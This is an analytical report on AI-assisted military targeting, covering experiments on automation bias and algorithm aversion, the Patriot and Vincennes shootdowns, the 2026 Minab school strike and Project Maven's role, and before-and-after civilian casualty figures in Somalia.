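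A batch check therefore suits gradual or general changes, such as a new sensor or the first snow. It would probably miss one image of a strange vehicle among 99 ordinary ones. Neither kind of check can detect a good decoy, because a good decoy looks familiar. The models also label many unfamiliar images correctly, so an alert is a reason to look more closely, not proof of an error.

### Checking with another kind of sensor

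Radar can replace optical images spoiled by cloud or darkness, and it can help expose decoys. In a hypothetical example, a region contains 20 missile launchers and 80 inflatable copies, and an optical detector flags 90 percent of each. It flags 18 launchers and 72 decoys, so only 20 percent of the flagged objects are real launchers. A radar detector then examines the flagged objects and confirms 90 percent of the launchers but only 25 percent of the decoys, because most of the decoys reflect radar differently from metal.

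| | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical only | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Optical and radar | 16 | 18 | 47% |

The second sensor more than doubles the share of flags that are real launchers, but it also causes the system to miss about two more launchers. If the decoys also look real on radar, that share stays at 20 percent. Shaya's results suggest that the radar detector might also reject real launchers seen from an unfamiliar angle.

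A second sensor can't correct an error in a record. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, but it can only outline the ones in its data. If a barracks has become a school, it may look much the same as before to a camera and a radar. Both would correctly detect a building but might not show that its use had changed.

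## Automation bias and algorithm aversion: what the experiments show

A person who reviews a model's output can catch a wrong label before anyone acts on it, but automation bias makes this less likely. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's correct advice.

Automation bias takes two forms, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as when an analyst confirms a detector's label of "launcher" on a bus. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, such as when an analyst skips an image in which the detector missed a real launcher.

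*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) gives two reasons why people might trust a machine too much. Accepting a ready-made answer saves mental effort, and sharing a decision with a machine can make people feel less to blame for a bad outcome. But people have relied on their own eyes all their lives, and may prefer them to an unfamiliar tool even when they know the tool is at least as accurate.

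### Telling bias from justified trust

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Kahn and colleagues used these four categories to score their experiment at West Point, the US Military Academy. The table leaves out errors of omission, in which the machine gives no advice.

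Accepting one wrong label doesn't prove that an analyst has automation bias. Suppose a detector labels 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, and an analyst working alone would get 80 right. If the analyst cannot tell which five labels are wrong, the best policy is to accept all 100, including the five errors. Confirming "launcher" despite having a clear photograph of a bus would be over-reliance.

Researchers can test whether people's decisions are correct, or whether people treat the same advice differently when it comes from a machine rather than a human. The two tests may give different results. For example, a commander who approves 90 percent of proposed strikes, whether a machine or a human proposes them, shows no preference for machines but could still approve most of the machine's mistakes.

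### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could identify the aircraft by its wings, wing tips and tail, though the researchers partly or fully hid some of these features.

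After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn also randomised whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the scale changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25 percent further up the scale, then fell to 16 percent at the top. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

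The position of the peak is uncertain. It was near the average score of 0.22 in the raw data but at about 0.42 according to the model's coefficients, and at least three-quarters of participants scored below 0.42. The 16 percent figure also appears to be for a score of 1.0, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the same coefficients give a rate of about 20 percent, so the best-informed participants changed their answers about as often as the least informed.

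The experiment also counted a switch from a wrong answer to a right one the same as a switch from right to wrong. In practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The curve therefore describes openness to AI advice, which leads to automation bias only when the advice is wrong.

An analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring good judgement. For people who did badly in practice, it gives the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected an error instead of creating one. The share was about 50 percent among those with little AI background, roughly what blind switching would produce if half the advice was wrong, and nearly 70 percent among those with the most. This suggests that knowing more about AI may help people recognise which advice to follow, although the groups could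 differ in other ways too.

### Cadets at West Point

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
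|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which hardly affected the civilians. Neither group treated AI very differently from a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice, and the civilians' rates were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. (A separate table in the paper gives higher overall rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, without explaining the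 difference.)

Listening more to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it could not improve accuracy in this experiment. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was presumably wrong about as often as the other one. The result shows that cadets respond to claims about reliability, but not that they can tell when those claims are false.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their regression offers little support for the AI part, since AI background did not predict errors once the model accounted for which group a person belonged to. However, the model fitted a straight line, so it would have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.

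The groups also differed in other ways. Of the cadets, 72 percent were male and 59 percent studied science or engineering, compared with 43 percent and 36 percent of the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey three years before the cadets. Above all, the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft, and people who are confident of an answer have less reason to change it. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

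Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high, because the scoring counted advice as followed only when a cadet changed an answer to match it. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after seeing that the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

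The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, about 44 percent of the 1,180 easy rounds they completed. The AI gave advice in about 44 percent of all rounds, which suggests that the 516 include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start. If the advice was right in half of the 516, the reported figure would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

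### A replica of a targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross made the experiments more like a real strike decision. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a detailed replica of an AI targeting system that a military uses and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments.

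Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the target. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

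This experiment is the most relevant to targeting because its participants belonged to an army that uses such systems and the screen resembled a real one. It is also evidence against the common assumption that officers will simply defer to AI. Shereshevsky criticizes legal and ethical scholars for repeating this assumption without testing it, though he calls his own work a single study with clear limitations.

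But the result concerns a preference between two sources. It would count as algorithm aversion in the four-box table only if participants should have approved the strikes they refused. Suppose officers approve 70 percent of strikes proposed by people and 60 percent of those proposed by AI. They are warier of the AI, but if they cannot tell which of its targets are wrong, they will still approve 60 percent of the wrong ones. Shereshevsky's summary gives the direction of the effects, but not their size or how often participants approved a mistaken target.

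### Trainee officers and on-screen labels

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested whether labels on a video change decisions to shoot among 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In every clip, a stranger carried either a weapon or a harmless device such as a phone, and the participant could shoot with a mouse click or hold fire. Some clips had correct labels in the style of target-recognition software, some had wrong labels and some had none.

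Labels made no significant difference in the first round, with 54 participants. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 participants. They again found no significant effect.

| Percent of decisions that were correct | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
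| Blurred footage | 69.4 | 66.7 | 72.2 |

The participants made enough mistakes that help would have been useful. In one series of clips, the stranger sometimes carried an oddly shaped camera. When he wore military clothing and the footage was clear, the statistical model's estimate of the chance of a correct decision was 94 percent if he held a rifle, but only 32 percent if he held the camera. By that estimate, most participants would have shot an unarmed man. The researchers conclude that participants tended to hesitate before firing, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

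The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The blurred round produced about 108 decisions for each kind of label. Even if those decisions were independent, a difference of up to about 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Participants reported that a wrong label had harmed their decision more often with blurred footage (45 percent of cases) than with clear footage (34 percent).

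Many participants also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. According to Dobos and colleagues, the researchers had warned participants at the start that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Decision | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Openness to AI advice rose and then fell with AI background |
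| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approve a strike or not | Fewer approvals when the information came from AI |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | No significant effect of labels |

The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different outcomes: changed answers, approved strikes or correct decisions. A group could score high on one and low on another.

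The tasks also differed in how much evidence people could see for themselves. The Australian trainees could see the stranger's hands, so a label added little to what they believed they had seen. An officer reading a target file usually can't see the evidence directly and has to trust someone else. The stakes differed too, since a wrong answer about a drawing of an aircraft harms nobody, while the Israeli participants had to imagine killing civilians. Their reluctance was greatest when they expected the most harm.

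The order of events may matter even more. In both aircraft experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. Maven's users see the detector's yellow box first, so they have no earlier judgement of their own to protect them from its influence.

Time pressure and repetition probably increase automation bias in real work. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. The Australian trainees said they had ample time, and some found the clips too slow. An analyst on a long shift, with a queue of alerts and a commander waiting, has more reason to accept a label without checking it. Participants in an experiment also know that someone is studying their decisions, which may make them more careful.

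None of the four experiments measured errors of omission either. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this about their own design, in which people could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The gap matters for satellite imagery because a detector's output may determine which pictures an analyst opens. An analyst who is sceptical of every yellow box could still miss a launcher that the detector did not mark.

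The experiments are therefore good evidence that military personnel do not automatically obey an AI system. None of them tested months of routine use, so they are much weaker evidence of how personnel would behave after that long.

### When a machine is almost always right

People who used an accurate system routinely for months would also see it fail less often than in the aircraft experiments, where the advice was wrong about half the time. Such a system might go for weeks without an obvious mistake. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low.

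Checking is less rewarding when errors are rare. If a check takes five minutes and the machine is wrong 20 percent of the time, an analyst finds an error every 25 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong 2 percent of the time, each error takes more than four hours to find, and most people would eventually check less.

This does not make an accurate machine worse overall. In the invented example below, people catch 80 percent of a mediocre detector's errors but only 10 percent of a good detector's, and they never reject a correct label.

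| | Labels that are wrong | Errors people catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre detector, normal conditions | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Good detector, normal conditions | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Mediocre detector, first snow | 40% | 80% | 8% |
| Good detector, first snow | 40% | 10% | 36% |

In normal conditions the good detector leads to fewer mistakes, even though its users are more biased. If snow makes both detectors wrong 40 percent of the time and people keep checking as they did before, the good detector becomes much more dangerous than the other. Maven's models failed in the snow in Ukraine, and Lehmann and colleagues found that image models stayed overconfident under cloud, so confidence scores might not show that conditions had changed.

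An agency could keep its analysts alert, and learn how many errors they catch, by occasionally inserting cases with labels it knows are wrong. The Australian study suggests, though, that a few visible mistakes may lead people to ignore the machine entirely.

### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how, in practice, the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis, two older air-defence systems. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, help to identify them and can fire with or without a person's approval.

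During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft as threats and shot them down, killing three people. Army guidance from the previous year made automatic engagement the default because crews would have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said that crews were trained through rote drills instead of practice in judgement. The system also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, it was in a semi-automatic mode that required human approval, and operators approved engagements based on wrong identifications.

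These were errors of commission, but automation bias explains only part of them. The Army had chosen the default mode, designed the drills and taught its crews to react quickly. An operator who follows orders to trust a machine may not be unusually inclined to trust it. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues likewise distinguish an individual's bias from procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Over-reliance includes both. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed the Patriot incidents on a series of human and machine failures, including problems with the system's displays, software and operating philosophy.

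The Navy gave people a larger role, with several qualified sailors helping to identify an aircraft even when Aegis could do it automatically. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

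Judged by outcome, the Aegis incident counts as algorithm aversion, because the system was right and the crew acted against it. Kahn and colleagues say that the crew rejected the system's output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita more cautiously say that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Teaching sailors to trust Aegis would help if the crew had read the display and disbelieved it, but if stress led them to misread it, a clearer display or a second person reading the altitude aloud would probably help more.

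Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a 1991 manual, which warns that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may malfunction and tells crews to assume an aircraft is an enemy if it does not respond correctly and time is short. But the manual dates from three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what Navy training had taught the Vincennes crew.

In both cases people expected an attack, had little time and treated a harmless aircraft as hostile. The Patriot operators accepted a machine's identification of a threat, while the Vincennes crew overrode a machine that had not identified one. Fear of an attack could explain both decisions without any general attitude towards machines. To test this, researchers would have to vary whether the advice is "enemy" or "friend" under real pressure, and report the errors separately for each type of advice.

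Two disasters are also not enough to tell which service had the safer policy. Both systems have been in use for decades, and a fair comparison would have to count their correct decisions as well as their failures.

### Measured effects of training, explanations and warnings

A good countermeasure must reduce automation bias without increasing algorithm aversion, or the reverse. In a hypothetical example, a machine gives correct advice on 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions.

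| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person follows all advice | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Person becomes more suspicious and rejects a quarter of all advice at random | 20 | 15 | 65 |
| Person gets better at spotting errors | 4 | 8 | 88 |

General suspicion of the advice reduces cases of automation bias from 20 to 15, but it also reduces correct decisions because most of the advice is good. This would look like an improvement in a study that reported only how often people followed wrong advice.

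Training has the weakest direct evidence because none of the four experiments randomly assigned people to receive it. The West Point comparison is consistent with a benefit, and so is Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people with more AI background made better use of advice when they were bad at the task. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias, but the size of the benefit remains unknown.

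Telling cadets how well an adviser had been tested nearly doubled the rate at which they changed their answers. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey, this information mattered mainly to people who already had at least average trust in AI, while those with less trust paid little attention to it. A test record can therefore help to correct over-reliance only if users read it and the tests resemble the conditions in which those users work.

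*Black Box Warfare* found that explanations changed behaviour, with fuller information closing the gap between AI and human sources. According to the abstract, it also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. Greater acceptance is an improvement if the system's targets are correct, but a persuasive explanation could lead to more wrongful strikes if they are wrong. A National Intelligence University study (2023) did measure accuracy, and found that experienced professionals did better on cognitive tasks with AI agents that gave more explainable recommendations. However, self-rated experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

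The same study found that presentation alone can affect trust. People who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept recommendations about user-interface settings when the program presented them differently each time. A designer could therefore raise acceptance without improving the advice.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A targeting system could build in independent verification by asking an analyst to label an object before showing the model's label, much as the aircraft experiments did, though this would take longer.

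Verification also requires a separate source. An analyst who checks the label "military compound" against the database it came from will find a match even if the record is out of date, as the record for the school in Minab reportedly was. A recent photograph of children in the yard could reveal the error, but only if someone looks for it before the strike.

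## The Minab school strike and Maven's record in operations

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and a US database still listed it as part of that base. US Central Command was using Maven to prepare its target lists, so the strike has become the main case in the debate over AI in targeting. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of what is publicly known comes from anonymous officials.

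### The strike and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Staff at the school decided to send the pupils home and called their parents, according to a July reconstruction by the Associated Press (AP), *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Many parents had not yet arrived when the first missile hit.

Accounts differ on when the school was hit. The provincial governor said it was around 10:45, as a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March. A teacher who survived remembered the first missile at about 11:16 and a second less than a minute later, according to the incident record of Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian harm. Iran's education ministry counted three missiles. Video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school,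 and only the United States was firing Tomahawks in this war, as The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* noted in March.

The reported death tolls also differ. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* cites Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN fact-finding mission.

| Who counted | Date | Deaths | Children |
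|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | March | 168 | Accounts differ |
| Iran's UN ambassador | March | At least 175 | "Most" |
| Minab's prosecutor | 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | October (latest update) | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | September | 157 | 123 |

The later counts are probably more reliable. Doctors initially could not identify about 40 percent of the bodies, and the prosecutor revised the earlier official figure of 168 after further investigation. Airwars checked the prosecutor's list against independent sources and matched 152 of the 156 names. The UN mission's figures are the same as Airwars' minimum, so the two may share a source.

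### An old label on a new school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation, published that September, which reported that a playground and sports markings also appeared years before the strike.

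An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. A US official gave AP a similar account in July, saying that one analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier but the people developing targets never learned of it.

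The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Outdated data was already a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The US Government Accountability Office had pointed out weaknesses in the system by 2020.

The military also keeps a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the list was known to be out of date and that work to update it stopped when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre's staff. If the school was missing from the list, Maven's map would not have marked it, and staff would have lost a second chance to catch the error.

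In March, the New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary finding that Central Command had fired on coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). People briefed on the investigation could not yet say why staff had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it (The New York Times, 2026).

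### Warnings and skipped checks

The military's target-development platform alerts users to re-verify old intelligence. In July 2026, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had received such warnings about targets in Iran and had gone ahead anyway. Reed (2026) reports in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* that one message stated the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason for going ahead, because commanders were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.

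A warning that the school's entry was old may not have made it stand out. If most entries were old, most would have carried the same warning, and commanders would have had to order a check of every old entry to find the few sites that had changed.

Such a check was feasible. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder. If checking each target against recent images took 20 minutes (an invented figure), about 42 analysts could check all 1,000 in one eight-hour shift. The school was also a fixed building whose record had been wrong for about ten years, and the United States had helped choose the date of the attack, so most of the time pressure was self-imposed.

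US targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official said skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

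Bryant, who has called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept that old imagery is common at the start of the process. Staff are then supposed to corroborate it and examine the target and any civilians nearby in as close to real time as possible. The sky over Minab was clear that morning, so clouds would not have stopped an optical satellite or drone from taking a new picture.

### What Maven contributed

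People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school's site among its recommended targets for the first day. According to EconoTimes, they also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

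Maven's recommendation relied on a record that people had failed to correct, which is a different kind of error from mistaking a bus for a launcher. Nothing published so far suggests that an image detector mislabeled the building.

It is also unclear which part of Maven produced the recommendation. It could have come from a ranking algorithm, an ordinary database search or the language model Claude, which Maven still used at the time. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran. A language model that missed a contradictory document would need a different fix from a search that returned every site labelled "Revolutionary Guard".

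Under US doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in Minab, though this was not a finding of the inquiry. Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered the attack. It is not publicly known how long the person who approved the strike spent on the file, or whether the file included a recent picture.

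### People, databases or AI

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. The compound had probably been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. The military was using AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, rather than known, fixed ones like this naval base.

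Bloomberg's September account gives Maven a larger role, and its sources were better placed to know because they had been involved in the internal review. Albergotti's sources mostly described how the military normally handles such a target. But Bloomberg's sources were anonymous too, and officials whose colleagues failed to check a target have a reason to put some of the blame on software. The many articles that repeat Bloomberg's findings are not independent confirmation.

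According to both accounts, the failure began with an outdated record. Albergotti's sources thought that analysts had missed the changes at the site or failed to enter them in the database. The 2019 note suggests that analysts failed to enter them. The table shows what seems to have failed at each step and what might have happened without AI.

| Step | What failed | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the record after the school was separated | People and the database | Same failure |
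| Passing on the 2019 note | Unconnected databases | Same failure |
| Re-verifying old targets | Commanders in a hurry | Perhaps fewer targets to check |
| Recommending targets for the first day | Maven, using the wrong record | Staff could have chosen the site from the same record |
| Reviewing the risk to civilians | Staff cuts and decisions about the team's role | Same failure |
| Approving the strike | People who trusted the recommendation too much | Perhaps more doubt, but the same wrong record |

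Three of the six failures had little or nothing to do with AI. The Guard's navy was a top target, and the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, so planners without Maven would probably have attacked the base too. Given the same record, they might well have included the school.

Maven could still have made the error less likely to be caught. When staff spend hours compiling a list by hand, they have more chances to notice a playground or search for the building's name. Saving that time does no harm if staff use it for checking, but here it seems to have gone into striking more targets sooner. Over-reliance on AI is therefore a plausible contributing cause, but the evidence for the outdated record and the skipped checks is stronger because several news organisations reported them from their own sources.

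Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite images, and Reuters found that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Military experts he interviewed said reviewers who noticed something odd could have requested such a comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did. However, a person had already found the changes in 2019. If a model had reported them to the same unconnected tool, no commander would have seen that report either.

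### An inquiry without a published report

In March, while President Donald Trump was still blaming Iran, two US officials told The Intercept that the inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack. One called it a "targeting error". An officer from outside Central Command completed a version of the report in April. By early July, Central Command still held it and had not ordered a standard review, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts examine all available intelligence about a strike. Three sources told CNN this was highly unusual. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years.

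On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Crust News's summary, the report attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not published the report by early December 2026. Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, has acknowledged only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

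In a September report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department rejected the report as not credible. The mission's finding concerns the legal responsibility of the United States and would not depend on whether Maven or a staff member had put the school on the list.

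### More AI as the remedy

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

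An automated check could make better use of analysts' time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and a model flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 990. At 20 minutes each, analysts could examine the 108 flagged targets in 36 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole list. This would be much better than checking nothing but worse than carefully checking every target, because the model would miss one civilian site.

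The calculation assumes that someone examines every flag. Before the Minab strike, commanders bypassed the alerts they already had, and new ones will be just as easy to bypass unless an unresolved flag blocks a strike. The check must also use evidence other than the original record. Public maps could provide it, so some targeting experts want software to compare targets with services such as Google Maps. An out-of-date map would not help, and neither would a model that searched the same database again.

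Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst used it to discover that a site is a school and removed the site from one strike list, the site could still appear on the next list because the old database entry would remain. Officials also stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

The Pentagon has cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and has developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). An assistant can search records faster than a person, but someone still has to investigate when the records conflict.

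### Barisha in 2019 and Iraq in 2024

AI seems to have made more difference to the outcome in Barisha, a Syrian village. A US attack there during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi killed two men in a vehicle. US forces had aimed most of their surveillance at Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away, and missed the vehicle until Maven detected it. The survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm.

Without Maven, the commander might not have known about the vehicle, and the men might have lived. But a vehicle near a raid can carry armed reinforcements, so detecting it was useful to the troops.

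The US military rejected Barakat's claim to be a civilian. It opened a second review in response to an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Shabibi reports that Maven's part in the attack became public only with Katrina Manson's book in 2026. Public evidence is therefore not enough to establish what the commander saw or how much the detection influenced the decision to attack.

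Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said in February 2024 that computer vision had helped to find the targets of strikes in Iraq that month. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. These statements show that an AI-assisted operation harmed a civilian, but not that AI misidentified anything, because a strike on a correctly identified target can also kill someone nearby.

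### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to examine many strikes together. Manson reports that Maven's algorithms arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. Shabibi writes in *Maven's dawn* (2026) that the models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives his figures, from which the deaths per strike and the changes can be calculated.

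| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. An increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

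That higher rate could also be due to chance. The shares in the table correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 before Maven and 31 out of 153 after. If the true risk had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, a gap at least this large would occur more than a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because one strike on a crowded place can change the average.

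The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in the same year. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so US forces there no longer needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike, even if Maven had no effect. Maven could also have contributed to the increase in strikes by finding more targets, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two causes.

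Researchers could better separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules by comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not, but the Pentagon keeps that information secret. They could also look for a country where the United States loosened its rules at the same time without introducing Maven. If deaths per strike rose by a third there too, the rules would be the more likely explanation.

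Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample. The data fit his more modest conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but they are also consistent with Maven having prevented some deaths in a campaign that had become more dangerous for civilians.

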